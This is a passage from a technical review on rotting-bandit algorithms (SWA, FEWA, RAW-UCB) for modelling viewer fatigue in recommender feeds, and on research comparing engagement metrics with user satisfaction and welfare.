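General tiredness with the task could weaken this inference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that few people normally read 50 comics at once, and that doing so may itself cause boredom. Suppose each comic lowers the rating of every later one by 0.03 points, whatever its series. In the block order, the last series fills places 41 to 50. In rotation, the same series comes 18 places earlier on average, so its average rating would be 0.54 points higher. Tiredness would then account for almost the whole difference found for the liberal comics, without any recovery.

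However, the same tiredness would make the series that came first score 0.54 points lower in rotation. Across all five series the differences would cancel out, because both groups read 50 comics and would lose the same total to tiredness. In the experiment, all five series scored higher in rotation, so this tiredness could explain the result for one series but not for all five. If people tired of the task faster when the comics came in blocks, that would itself be an effect of order, which the rotting model excludes.

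Chance is a more serious concern. The average total was 317 points in rotation and 302 in blocks, but individual totals ranged from roughly 200 to more than 400. With about 40 people in each group, a 15-point gap could easily arise if one group happened to have more generous raters. That would also shift the ratings of all five series in the same direction. The published interval for the liberal comics is probably too narrow, because the calculation resampled ratings as if each person's ratings were unrelated to one another. The p-values also look too small given how much the totals varied.

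The results also depended on how often people read comics. Daily readers rated all five series higher in blocks, by 0.39 to 0.69 points, while less frequent readers gave higher ratings in rotation, by 0.55 to 1.47 points. If this difference is real, some people enjoy a long run of one series and others need variety, and a model based only on the number of pulls is wrong for both. But each comparison involved only 16 to 23 people per group, so a few unusual raters could have had a large effect.

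A design in which each person tries both conditions would reduce this problem. *WatchLens* (2026) describes such an experiment with 1,000 popular short videos in five categories. After each video, one version recommended videos from the same category and the other recommended videos from all five. The version appeared to affect how long people watched each video and whether they went on to another. Unlike the comics trial, this experiment did not keep the number of videos from each category equal. The rotting model also predicts a difference between the two versions, since a category's appeal falls faster when all the recommendations come from it. A stricter test would give each person the same number of videos from every category in both versions and change only their order.

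## How adaptive-window algorithms learn, and what they guarantee

The greedy policy requires the current value of every arm. In practice, a recommender has to estimate these values from the noisy rewards of past pulls, many of which may date from when the viewer was less tired of the arm.

### Old rewards mislead and recent ones are noisy

Take the viewer whose chance of finishing a cooking video starts at 60% and falls by one percentage point with each showing. After 40 showings, the chance for the next video is 20%. The system could estimate this figure by averaging the results of the most recent showings, but it would have to decide how many to include:

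| Showings in the average | How far the average overstates the next value | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point | 41 points |
| 5 | 3 points | 19 points |
| 10 | 5.5 points | 14 points |
| 20 | 10.5 points | 10 points |
| 40 | 20.5 points | 8 points |

The best number of results to average depends on how fast the viewer is tiring, which is also unknown. If the chance had been 20% all along, averaging all 40 results would be best.

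Because the rotting assumption means an arm's value never rises, an average of its past rewards can overstate its next value but, apart from noise, can't understate it. An algorithm can therefore pass over an arm whose average is convincingly low over any stretch of its past pulls. In this respect the problem is easier than one where values can rise, because the arm might then have improved since its last pull and the algorithm would have to keep checking it.

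### One window for every arm

Levine and colleagues use a window of fixed length $M$, chosen in advance. Their algorithm, Sliding-Window Average (SWA), first pulls every arm $M$ times in rotation. From then on it pulls the arm with the highest average over its last $M$ rewards. The window length is

$$M=\left\lceil \alpha\left(\frac{4\sigma T}{K}\right)^{2/3}\bigl(\log(\sqrt2\,T)\bigr)^{1/3}\right\rceil .$$

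Here $K$ is the number of arms, $T$ is the horizon, and $\alpha$ is a constant that the user of the algorithm sets. The noise level $\sigma$ is at most 0.5 when all rewards lie between 0 and 1. All logarithms are natural.

For rewards of at most 1, the guarantee is strongest when $\alpha$ is about 0.63. With ten topics, 10,000 showings and $\sigma=0.5$, that value gives a window of 213 showings, so the opening rotation takes 2,130 showings, more than a fifth of the horizon.

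The proof explains why the window has to be so long. With high probability, the random error in an average of $M$ rewards stays below

$$q=2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(\sqrt2\,T)}{M}} .$$

As long as it does, SWA pulls each arm at most $M$ times when its value is more than $2q$ below the best available. These pulls add at most $KM$ to the regret if rewards never exceed 1, and the other pulls add at most $2qT$. A longer window raises the first bound and lowers the second. The window length that best balances the two gives regret of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor. In the ten-topic example, $2q$ is about 0.42, so the proof does not rule out SWA repeatedly showing a topic that the viewer finishes 30% of the time when they would finish another 70% of the time.

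SWA also needs to know the horizon in advance. If nobody knows how long the viewer will stay, Levine and colleagues run SWA with assumed horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which weakens the guarantee by a constant factor. They tested this version in simulations of 30,000 pulls. One arm was always worth 0.5, while the other was worth 1 for its first 7,500 pulls and 0.4 afterwards. SWA had lower regret than three standard bandit algorithms in all 100 runs.

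### FEWA: filtering over growing windows

In 2019, Seznec and colleagues replaced the single window with many. Their algorithm is called Filtering on Expanding Window Average (FEWA), and it repeats the following steps at every round $t$:

1. Start with all the arms and a window of $h=1$, which contains only each arm's latest reward.
2. Drop any arm whose average over the window is more than $2c(h)$ below the highest average.
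3. Lengthen the window by one and filter the remaining arms again.
4. When the window covers the entire history of one of the remaining arms, pull that arm.

The allowance for noise is

$$c(h)=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{10\log t}{h}} .$$

FEWA's margin for noise is wide for short windows, so one abandoned video doesn't eliminate a topic. A large fall in value can show up in a fairly short window, while a small difference between two arms takes a long one to detect. FEWA compares every arm again in the next round, so it can return to a topic it had passed over if the others get worse.

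A rested arm's value depends only on how many times it has been pulled, so FEWA loses reward only by pulling some arms more often than the best plan does. Suppose it pulls one arm $h$ times too many. With high probability, the filter keeps the average value of those extra pulls within $4c(h)$ of the best value available. The total loss from them is therefore at most about $4h\,c(h)$, which grows only as $\sqrt h$ because $c(h)$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt h$. There can be at most $T$ extra pulls across all arms. The loss is largest when they are spread evenly, $T/K$ to each arm, which gives a total of order $K\sqrt{T/K}=\sqrt{KT}$.

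The full guarantee for FEWA's expected regret is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\le 13\,\sigma\left(\sqrt{KT}+K\right)\sqrt{\log T}+2KL .$$

As before, $L$ is the most that one pull can lower an arm's value, and arms that haven't been pulled have values between 0 and $L$. The final term accounts for sudden drops, since no algorithm can predict which pull will cause one.

In the standard stochastic bandit model, where each arm's average reward is fixed, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{KT}$. FEWA matches that rate up to a logarithmic factor even though its arms can decay in any pattern. The title *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* refers to this result.

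Comparing every window is slow. In a simulation with ten arms and 10,000 rounds, FEWA took 2,271 seconds on average. A version that uses only windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on took 7 seconds and had 22% more regret.

### RAW-UCB: the smallest of many optimistic estimates

Rotting Adaptive Window Upper Confidence Bound (RAW-UCB) replaces the filter with a single score for each arm. Seznec and colleagues presented it in 2020.

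An upper confidence bound is an average plus an allowance for noise, so it is deliberately optimistic. A standard algorithm of this kind calculates one bound from each arm's whole history and pulls the arm with the highest. RAW-UCB calculates a bound for every window that ends with the arm's latest reward, then keeps the smallest:

$$\text{index}_i(t)=\min_{1\le h\le N_i}\left[\hat\mu_i^{\,h}+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha\log t}{h}}\,\right].$$

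Here $N_i$ is the number of times the system has pulled arm $i$, $\hat\mu_i^{\,h}$ is the average of that arm's last $h$ rewards, and $\alpha$ sets how cautious the algorithm is. Because the arm is rotting, each bound is very likely to be at least as high as the arm's next value, so the smallest bound is the most informative. RAW-UCB pulls the arm with the largest index.

Suppose the reward is the share of each video that the viewer watches. The viewer watched 80% of each of the first 20 cooking videos and 20% of each of the next 20, as well as 40% of each of 40 football videos. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $\alpha=1.4$, the bounds for some of the windows are:

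| Window | Cooking | Football |
|---|---|---|
| Last 5 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| Last 10 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Last 20 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| All 40 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

The smallest bound is 0.59 for cooking and 0.68 for football, so RAW-UCB shows football. An algorithm that used the whole history would compare 0.78 with 0.68 and show cooking again.

Setting $\alpha = 1.4$ worked well in simulations, but the general proof for rested arms requires $\alpha \geq 5$. With $\alpha = 5$, cooking would still be ahead, by 0.94 to 0.92, and the feed would need more evidence before switching.

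RAW-UCB also reacts faster than SWA to a sudden change. Suppose that late in a horizon of 10,000 showings, a viewer who has always watched cooking videos to the end stops watching them altogether. Football is worth a steady 0.5, and the feed has shown it 1,000 times. SWA, with its window of 213, would show another 107 cooking videos before their average fell below football's. RAW-UCB with $\alpha=1.4$ would show about 20.

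With $\alpha=5$, RAW-UCB's guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\le 2\sqrt{10}\,\sigma\left(\sqrt{KT}+K\right)\sqrt{\log T}+6KL .$$

RAW-UCB's main term is half of FEWA's, because $2\sqrt{10}$ is about 6.3. In simulations with the cautious theoretical setting, RAW-UCB's regret was about a quarter of FEWA's. When Seznec and colleagues tuned both algorithms, their average regrets were much closer, though FEWA's results varied more from run to run.

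Both algorithms also have a stronger guarantee, of order $\log T$, for problems with a clear gap between the rewards that the best plan collects and those it does not collect. This guarantee may not help much when users tire of a topic gradually. If a topic loses one percentage point per showing, the first showing beyond the best plan is worth almost as much as the last one within it, so there is hardly any gap.

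### Regret against the best sequence

All three guarantees compare the algorithm with the best possible sequence of pulls, a more demanding standard than the best single arm. Exp3, an algorithm for rewards that can change arbitrarily, has a guarantee against the best single arm, but Seznec and colleagues point out that it has no known guarantee against the best sequence.

Under this standard, an algorithm can make up an early shortfall. In the earlier six-showing example, a feed that begins with three pulls of B has earned 15 after three showings, compared with 23 for the greedy policy, but both have earned 36 after six. Early experiments with an arm therefore don't reduce the final total if the best plan would have pulled the arm that many times anyway.

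### What the guarantees mean for one viewer

The formulas contain no unknown constants, so it is possible to put in numbers. Take a feed with ten topics, rewards between 0 and 1, $\sigma=0.5$ and $L=1$. Dividing each bound by the number of showings gives the largest average loss per showing that the proof allows:

| Showings | SWA | FEWA | RAW-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
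| 1,000,000 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

At 10,000 showings, SWA's guarantee is slightly better than FEWA's, despite its worse rate of growth. FEWA's advantage appears only over longer horizons.

A loss of 0.65 per showing is very large when the highest possible reward is 1. A feed that always got 0.9 could fall to 0.25 without violating the bound. Below about 3,900 showings, FEWA's bound is useless because it exceeds the total reward that a perfect feed could earn. The same is true of RAW-UCB's bound below about 950 showings.

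Someone who watches 100 videos a day takes more than three months to reach 10,000 and 27 years to reach a million. Over 27 years, the viewer's tastes will change for many reasons besides repetition, so the model is least likely to hold over the long periods needed for a strong guarantee.

The bounds are even less informative when a viewer tires quickly. In the three-topic feed where every topic loses one percentage point per showing, a viewer finishes about 33 videos in 100 showings under the best plan, but FEWA's bound on the number lost is 287. Even with an unlimited horizon, no algorithm could lose more than about 36 finished videos, because all three topics are worthless after 140 showings in total. The guarantee becomes useful only when the viewer tires slowly compared with the time needed to learn, so that arms keep enough value for thousands of showings.

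These figures are upper bounds on the worst case, so the algorithms may perform much better. The known lower bound for the same noise level, ten arms and 10,000 pulls is that any algorithm will lose at least about 16 in total, or 0.0016 per pull, on some problem. FEWA's bound is about 400 times larger, so its true worst case could lie anywhere in a wide range.

However, FEWA's proof relies on a wide allowance for noise. With the theoretical setting, the allowance is so wide that FEWA must rotate through all ten topics for roughly the first 650 showings, even if the viewer finishes every video on one topic and none on the others. Seznec and colleagues therefore used much less cautious settings in their 2019 simulations, but the guarantee doesn't cover those settings.

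A platform could learn faster if it already knew something about how people tire. Levine and colleagues consider a case where each arm's rewards decline along one of a known, finite list of curves. Their algorithm picks the curve that best fits the rewards so far and uses it to predict the next value. If the curves are different enough and all fall towards zero, total expected regret tends to zero over long horizons. A platform might obtain such a list from earlier users, but the guarantee would then depend on new users tiring in the same ways.

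### Why pooling users doesn't solve the problem

A large platform can quickly collect a million showings by pooling its users. The horizon in the formula would be long enough for a strong guarantee, but the number of pulls would no longer measure how tired any one person is. The pooled count is the same whether a thousand people have each seen an article once or one person has seen it a thousand times, although only the person who has seen it repeatedly is tired of it.

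Suppose 100 readers each have a 60% chance of clicking an article the first time they see it and a 30% chance the second time. If the site shows it to everybody once before showing it to anybody twice, the pooled click rate is 60% for the first 100 showings and 30% for the next 100, so the article is a valid rotting arm. If the site instead shows it to each reader twice in a row, the expected rate alternates between 60% and 30%. The arm's value then rises every time a new reader arrives, which violates the model's assumptions even though each reader tires exactly as before.

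The examples Levine and colleagues use to motivate the model allow this confusion. In one, an advertisement loses its effect on a single user. They also cite the decline in articles' click rates with exposure, which could refer to one reader or to a whole audience.

Treating each user-topic pair as a separate arm would restore the link between pulls and fatigue. But FEWA's bound per showing depends mainly on $K/T$, the ratio of arms to showings. With a million users, both numbers are a million times larger, so the guarantee is no stronger than for one user.

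Algorithms can also share information across items. *Progressive Content Refinement with Decaying Reward Joint LinUCB* (2026) describes an algorithm that estimates an item's fresh value and rate of decay from its features, using parameters common to all items. It multiplies the optimistic estimate of the fresh value by $e^{-rN}$, where $r$ is the estimated rate of decay and $N$ is the number of times the system has shown the item. If $N$ counts one person's showings, the algorithm could predict how quickly that person will tire of a new item from how they tired of similar ones. Unlike FEWA and RAW-UCB, it assumes that each showing removes the same percentage of an item's remaining value.

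### When use and age both matter

RAW-UCB works whether every arm is rested or every arm is restless, without requiring the case to be specified. A feed that mixes the two kinds is much harder. Seznec and colleagues (2020) prove that every learning algorithm can then lose at least about $T/8$, even with two arms and no noise.

A feed with 100 showings illustrates their argument. Election coverage is worth 0.5 during the first 50 showings and nothing afterwards, because the election is over. Comedy is initially worth 1 to both possible viewers, but one never tires of it, while the other loses all interest after 50 comedy videos.

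The best plan for the viewer who never tires is to show only comedy, for a total of 100. The best plan for the other viewer is to show election coverage while it is still worth something and save the comedy for later, for a total of 75. The two viewers respond identically during the first 50 showings, so an algorithm can't tell which one it has. If it shows $n$ election videos in that time, it loses at least $n/2$ with the first viewer and at least $(50-n)/2$ with the second. These two bounds add up to 25, so at least one of the losses is 12.5 or more, which is $T/8$.

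The greedy policy does worse, even if it is given the exact current value of both arms. It first shows the second viewer 50 comedy videos, after which neither topic yields any reward. It earns 50 instead of 75, a loss of $T/4$.

More experience doesn't reduce the average loss per showing, which stays at about 0.125 because the construction works for any horizon. This is a worst case, and a platform that could predict when news would go out of date might avoid much of the loss. But the case is not far-fetched, because real feeds mix news with material that stays relevant.

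Tiredness that spreads between arms causes a similar problem. Genalti and colleagues show that RAW-UCB can still learn if arms fall into closed groups, such as topics with no overlap, though its regret may grow as fast as $T^{2/3}$. If the groups overlap, every algorithm can lose at least $T/12$. Their proof uses three arms related as in the earlier example, where food tours also tired the viewer of cooking and travel videos. Food tours look best at first. The feed should show only food tours if they will stay good forever, but avoid them from the start if the viewer will tire of them halfway through, and the early responses are the same in both cases.

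### An endless supply of new items

So far the number of arms has been small enough for an algorithm to try them all. A platform with millions of videos has too many to try, and rotting then makes learning harder than it is with fixed rewards. Kim and colleagues study an endless supply of arms whose starting values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they measure regret against a reward of 1 at every showing.

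Their algorithm keeps showing an item while an optimistic estimate of its value stays above a threshold, $1-\delta$. Once the estimate falls below that, the algorithm discards the item for good and tries a new one. Suppose each showing lowers an item's value by $\varrho$. Finding an item within about $\delta$ of the maximum takes roughly $1/\delta$ attempts, most of them with much worse items. A good item then lasts about $\delta/\varrho$ showings before it loses another $\delta$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average loss per showing is

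$$\underbrace{\frac{\varrho}{\delta^2}}_{\text{searching}}+\underbrace{\delta}_{\text{tolerating decline}} .$$

A stricter threshold reduces the second part but requires more searching. The two balance when $\delta=\varrho^{1/3}$, so the loss per showing is also about $\varrho^{1/3}$. Kim and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. Total regret is of order $\max(\varrho^{1/3}T,\sqrt T)$, where the $\sqrt T$ term is what an algorithm would lose if items never decayed.

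If each showing removes 0.001 from an item's value, the average loss is about 0.1 per showing. To reduce it to 0.01, items would have to wear out a thousand times more slowly. Once decay dominates, a longer horizon doesn't reduce the average loss, because the system always has to replace worn-out items.

The algorithm needs $\varrho$ to set its threshold. Kim and colleagues also give a version that does not need $\varrho$, but its regret can be of order $T^{3/4}$ even when decay is negligible. Suk and Kim (2025), in *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits*, avoid this extra regret. Their algorithm works with a random sample of items and keeps a running total of how far the rewards fall short of 1. If the total grows faster than expected for stable items, the algorithm restarts with a new sample.

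Users may also tire of an item suddenly. *An Adaptive Approach for Infinitely Many-armed Bandits under Generalized Rotting Constraints* (2024) limits either the total decline over all showings or the number of times an item's value drops, and lets any single drop be large. When starting values are spread evenly, Suk and Kim's bound on total loss for $S$ drops is of order $\sqrt{(S+1)T}$. If every item stays good for 100 showings and then collapses, there is about one drop per 100 showings, and the bound again gives an average loss of about 0.1.

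Suk and Kim also let an item's value rise after a showing, and their second algorithm has regret that depends only on the falls. It could therefore handle a song that improves over the first few plays. But regret is measured against a benchmark of 1, so when there are always excellent unseen items, there is nothing to gain by waiting for a mediocre one to improve. The algorithm might therefore drop a piece of music before a listener has heard it the eight times they need to enjoy it.

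### Tests with real and simulated data

The main test of RAW-UCB on real data used Yahoo front-page click data from May 2009, in which clicks declined during the evening and night. For each of eight evenings, Seznec and colleagues took the articles available for the full 12 hours and estimated each one's click rate at five-minute intervals. They treated these estimates as the true rates, simulated clicks from them, and ran each algorithm 500 times per evening.

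RAW-UCB consistently outperformed FEWA, and after tuning it also beat Exp3.S, a variant of Exp3 for environments in which the best arm changes. A fourth algorithm, GLR-UCB, restarts an arm's record when it detects a sudden change in reward. It performed about as well as RAW-UCB but took roughly ten times as long to run and needed the horizon in advance.

The decline in this test was restless, and the click rates pooled many readers' responses, so the simulation had no information about how often any one reader had seen an article. It shows that RAW-UCB can follow a realistic decline in pooled click rates, but is not evidence that it can follow one person's boredom.

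The tests with rested arms were all artificial. The standard one has 10,000 pulls and two arms, one always worth 0 and the other falling from $L/2$ to $-L/2$ after 2,500 pulls. RAW-UCB and FEWA worked for a wide range of values of $L$, while SWA needed a different $\alpha$ for small drops than for large ones. A single sudden drop is a good test of how quickly an algorithm reacts, but it doesn't resemble the gradual declines in the song experiments or the click logs.

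Testing these algorithms on real boredom would require either a live trial or logs from a feed that had varied the number of repeats at random. An ordinary log records how a viewer responded to, say, the twentieth cooking video after the 19 that the platform showed. A new algorithm might have shown only five by then, and the log doesn't show how the same viewer would have responded to a sixth at that moment.

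## What engagement reveals about preferences and welfare

A platform could run the ideal trial and learn exactly how often each viewer would finish a cooking video after any number of showings, and still not know what those rates meant for the viewer. Boredom is only one of several things that can lower a completion rate.

### Four explanations for the same fall

Imagine four viewers who each finished 60% of cooking videos in January and 30% in March.

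| What changed | Enjoyment of a cooking video watched with full attention | What might raise the completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer is bored with cooking videos | Lower | A break, or more variety |
| The viewer now has the feed on while doing something else | The same | Showing the videos at a quieter time |
| The viewer has learned the recipes they wanted | Perhaps the same, but the video is less useful | Harder recipes |
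| The viewer's taste has changed | Lower | Possibly nothing |

A log of completions would look the same for all four, although the best response is different for each.

Economists call this an identification problem because several explanations fit the same data, and more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. Suppose a viewer pays attention to 80% of cooking videos, finishes 75% of those, and never finishes a video without paying attention. The completion rate is 60%. It would drop to 30% if either the viewer's attention or interest halved while the other stayed the same. A million more records would give a more precise estimate of the 30%, but would not show which had changed. This problem would remain even if an experiment removed the selection effects that distort decay curves in ordinary logs.

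A steady completion rate is just as ambiguous, because people may keep watching out of habit, like the cinema-goers who ate stale popcorn.

### Longer sessions, lower utility

Kleinberg and colleagues turn their example of the party guest and the potato chips into a model of a feed. A user consumes items one at a time, and two systems influence whether the user continues. Items are worth $\bar v$ on average to the reflective system until it loses interest, and nothing afterwards. After each item, it remains interested with probability $q$. Each item also takes time that would have been worth $W$ elsewhere.

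The impulsive system affects only when the user stops. With probability $p$, an item appeals to this system and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content.

A session therefore has two phases. The user first sees an average of $1/(1-q)$ items that the reflective system wants, then an average of $p/(1-p)$ items that it doesn't want. The expected session length $T$ and utility $S$ are

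$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The reflective system also decides whether to open the app at all, and does so only if the expected utility isn't negative. With $\bar v=3$, $W=1$ and $q=0.5$, the results are:

| Moreishness $p$ | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
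| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | – | – | 0, because the user stays away | 0 |

As $p$ rises from 0 to 0.8, sessions become three times as long and the user's utility falls to zero. Above 0.8, a visit does more harm than good, so the user quits "cold turkey". A platform that measured only session length would see steady improvement until the user suddenly left.

Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If $p$ stays at 0 and $q$ rises to 5/6, the average session again lasts six items, but utility is 12. Average session length alone can't distinguish this feed from the one that gives the user zero utility.

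The example also shows that a log may contain little evidence of satiation. With $p=0.8$, the user has a 90% chance of continuing after each item while the reflective system is interested, and an 80% chance after that system loses interest. The value of the next item has fallen from 3 to 0, but a bandit algorithm that used continuation as its reward would record a drop of only ten percentage points.

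Content that is more moreish may also be better. Suppose each item's value is $3+p$ instead of 3. Utility is then highest at $p\approx0.29$, with sessions of about 2.4 items. Engagement is highest at $p\approx0.85$, with sessions of about 7.7 items and zero utility. Raising engagement therefore helps this user until sessions reach about 2.4 items, and hurts after that.

Engagement can be misleading even when users have no impulsive system. A short instructional series might be worth 3 per item and hold the user's interest for two items on average, giving a utility of 4. A padded version might be worth 1.5 per item and take four items, giving a utility of 2. The padded version gets more engagement because the user needs longer to get what they came for.

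Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, engagement can lead a platform to the wrong content only if that content is more moreish, or if it holds interest for longer but is worth less per item. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and all items have about the same value, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best available utility.

A platform could look for moreishness by inserting breaks into the feed. A break lets the user's reflective system take over, so it should have little effect on someone who still wants to watch and a large effect on someone who doesn't. Similarly, if autoplay raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish.

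The model is theoretical and includes no estimates from a real platform. It also assumes that users correctly predict how much a visit will be worth to them, and the argument that unhappy users will leave depends heavily on this assumption.

### When every click counts the same

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) finds a gap between engagement and utility even when users have no impulses to resist. In its model, the feed recommends two items each round, and the user picks whichever is worth more at that moment, or neither. Any pick counts as one unit of engagement.

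Items are either popular or niche. In the main example, a popular item has a base value of 1 for everyone, and picking nothing has a base value of 0. A niche item has a base value of −1 for most users, but a fraction $p$ of users value it at $(1-p)/p$. If $p$ is 0.001, one user in a thousand values niche items at 999. The value of each option also varies randomly from round to round, so users sometimes pick an item they don't usually like.

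Users pick an item in about 84% of rounds when a feed shows two popular items. Replacing one of them with a niche item lowers the rate to about 76% for users who don't care for the niche. An enthusiast would pick the niche item almost every time. That raises engagement only from 84% to about 100%, but it raises the value of the round from about 1.9 to 999. When enthusiasts are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows the niche item.

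Besbes and colleagues propose a policy that starts with one item of each kind and updates its estimate of whether the user is an enthusiast. When enthusiasts are very rare, this amounts to keeping the niche item until the user first passes it over. A user who doesn't care for the niche picks it by chance only 9% of the time, so the trial usually ends after one round. The table compares the policy's results with those of the policy that maximises engagement. The discount factor is the weight the platform gives the next round relative to the current one.

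| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The trial reduces engagement slightly, and only once, but an enthusiast benefits from it in every later round. As the discount factor approaches 1, average utility approaches what a platform could achieve if it knew everyone's taste from the start.

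The 53% gain is an average, and nearly all of it goes to the enthusiasts. With $p=0.001$, 999 users in a thousand are slightly worse off because they spend a round or so with a poorer choice. The policy is an improvement only if it is right to add one person's very large gain to everyone else's small losses. Besbes and colleagues also simulated less extreme differences in taste, with a platform that didn't know the values in advance. When few users liked niche items, exploring still reduced a patient platform's engagement very little and raised utility considerably.

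They leave satiation for future work, but their model suggests that it could also go unnoticed because a click shows that an item was worth more than the alternatives, not how much more. If an enthusiast's base value for niche items fell by 99%, from 999 to 10, they would still pick the niche item over a popular one more than 99.9% of the time, so the arm's recorded reward would barely change.

### What users say they want to see

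*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared engagement with preferences on Twitter. The researchers recruited 806 users in February 2023 and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

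Users rated engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall than chronologically ranked ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated engagement-ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets were also much angrier. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with chronological order, and a later audit, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), also found that users assigned to the algorithmic timeline used the platform more. Engagement ranking therefore increased time on the platform while showing people political tweets they rated lower.

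Milli and colleagues built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that they had rated highest. It contained less anger and less hostility between political groups. But hostility fell mainly because the timeline had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed based on what users say they want may therefore be better for them than one based on what they click on, without being better for anyone else. The experiment didn't test whether people would enjoy such a feed over weeks of use or tire of it.

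*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter. It compared how important each person considered 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, with the values expressed in posts. For posts by accounts the person followed, the average correlation was 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. Among those posts, however, the feed tended to promote ones expressing values the person cared about less, with an average correlation of −0.15.

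Part of the explanation may be that "engagement" covers different reactions. Posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The correlation was close to zero for replies, and slightly negative for Democrats, perhaps because people often reply to disagree. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with every post on a subject can make that subject look like an arm that never loses value on such a feed.

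Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation experimentally, and their data on individual reactions came from only 149 people. The mismatch was also much weaker for Republicans than for Democrats, and disappeared for Republicans in a repeat of the study. Stated values may also be inaccurate, since people may describe the person they would like to be.

### Habit and self-control

Another approach is to change people's incentives and see whether their behaviour still looks like something they would choose. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) paid some people to use social media less for a limited time and gave some people a way to limit their future screen time. According to Brookings' *Digital addiction evidence and policy implications*, the experiment took place in 2020 with roughly 2,000 American adults. It covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube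 and web browsers.

Use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit. The optional limits also reduced use substantially. This suggests a problem with self-control, because people whose use already matched their wishes would have had little reason to set limits that changed it. Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, and it measures the share of time spent, not the harm that the extra time does.

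They also found that people paid too little attention to how habits form and were only partly aware of their self-control problems. In the two-system model, users stay away if a visit would have negative utility, but this protects them less if they underestimate how long they will stay. In the example with $p=0.9$, a visit would last 11 items on average and have a utility of −5, but someone who expected to stop after two or three items would still open the app.

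Kleinberg and colleagues cite deactivation studies, in which researchers get people to stop using a social media platform for a while. The people who stopped did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. If time spent were a good measure of welfare, cutting that time to zero should have made them noticeably worse off. But these experiments only compare using a platform with not using it, so they can't show whether a different ranking would have been better or whether users had grown tired of what they were watching.

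### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* studies a short-video platform's attempt in spring 2022 to reduce late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. The study compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

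During the campaign week, the group with boosted reminders had 14.75% more late-night use and 2.18% more total use than the other group. Only 18% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the other group. If the reminders caused the entire difference, late-night use rose by about 93% among the people who saw one because of the boost. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use in the boosted group was still 3.6% higher.

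The proposed explanation is that the recommender had little data on whether some users would like celebrity videos, because it had been showing them few. The reminders produced new responses, and the system used them to adjust the feed after the campaign. Over the following eight weeks, games took up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations than in the comparison group and anime a 2.5% larger share, while books and cars took up smaller shares. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain most. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video ranking doesn't control, did not change.

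The evidence that use increased is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6%, far less than games, which is odd if the system had mainly learned that people wanted celebrities. If the explanation were right, use should also have changed more among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences in the data are small enough to be chance. The boost affected at most about one in 400 of a user's daily recommendations, so the size of the effect is surprising under any explanation.

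The same 14.75% increase could be good for users if the feed had discovered videos they really wanted, or bad for them if they were staying up later than they meant to. Nobody measured how they felt or how well they slept. The campaign failed in its aim of reducing late-night viewing, though it did well by the usual measures of a recommender's success.

### Asking users directly

Many platforms already supplement behavioural data with surveys. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which used surveys about individual items. Few users answer, so platforms train models to predict how the rest would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions accounted for around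 4% of the variation in actual answers.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, describe Kuaishou's more direct attempt. On about 0.5% of views, the app shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?", which users can answer with satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. They respond less than 2% of the time, which gives less than one answer per 10,000 views. At that rate, someone who watches 100 videos a day would answer fewer than four questions a year on average, far too few to trace how their enjoyment of one topic changes with repetition.

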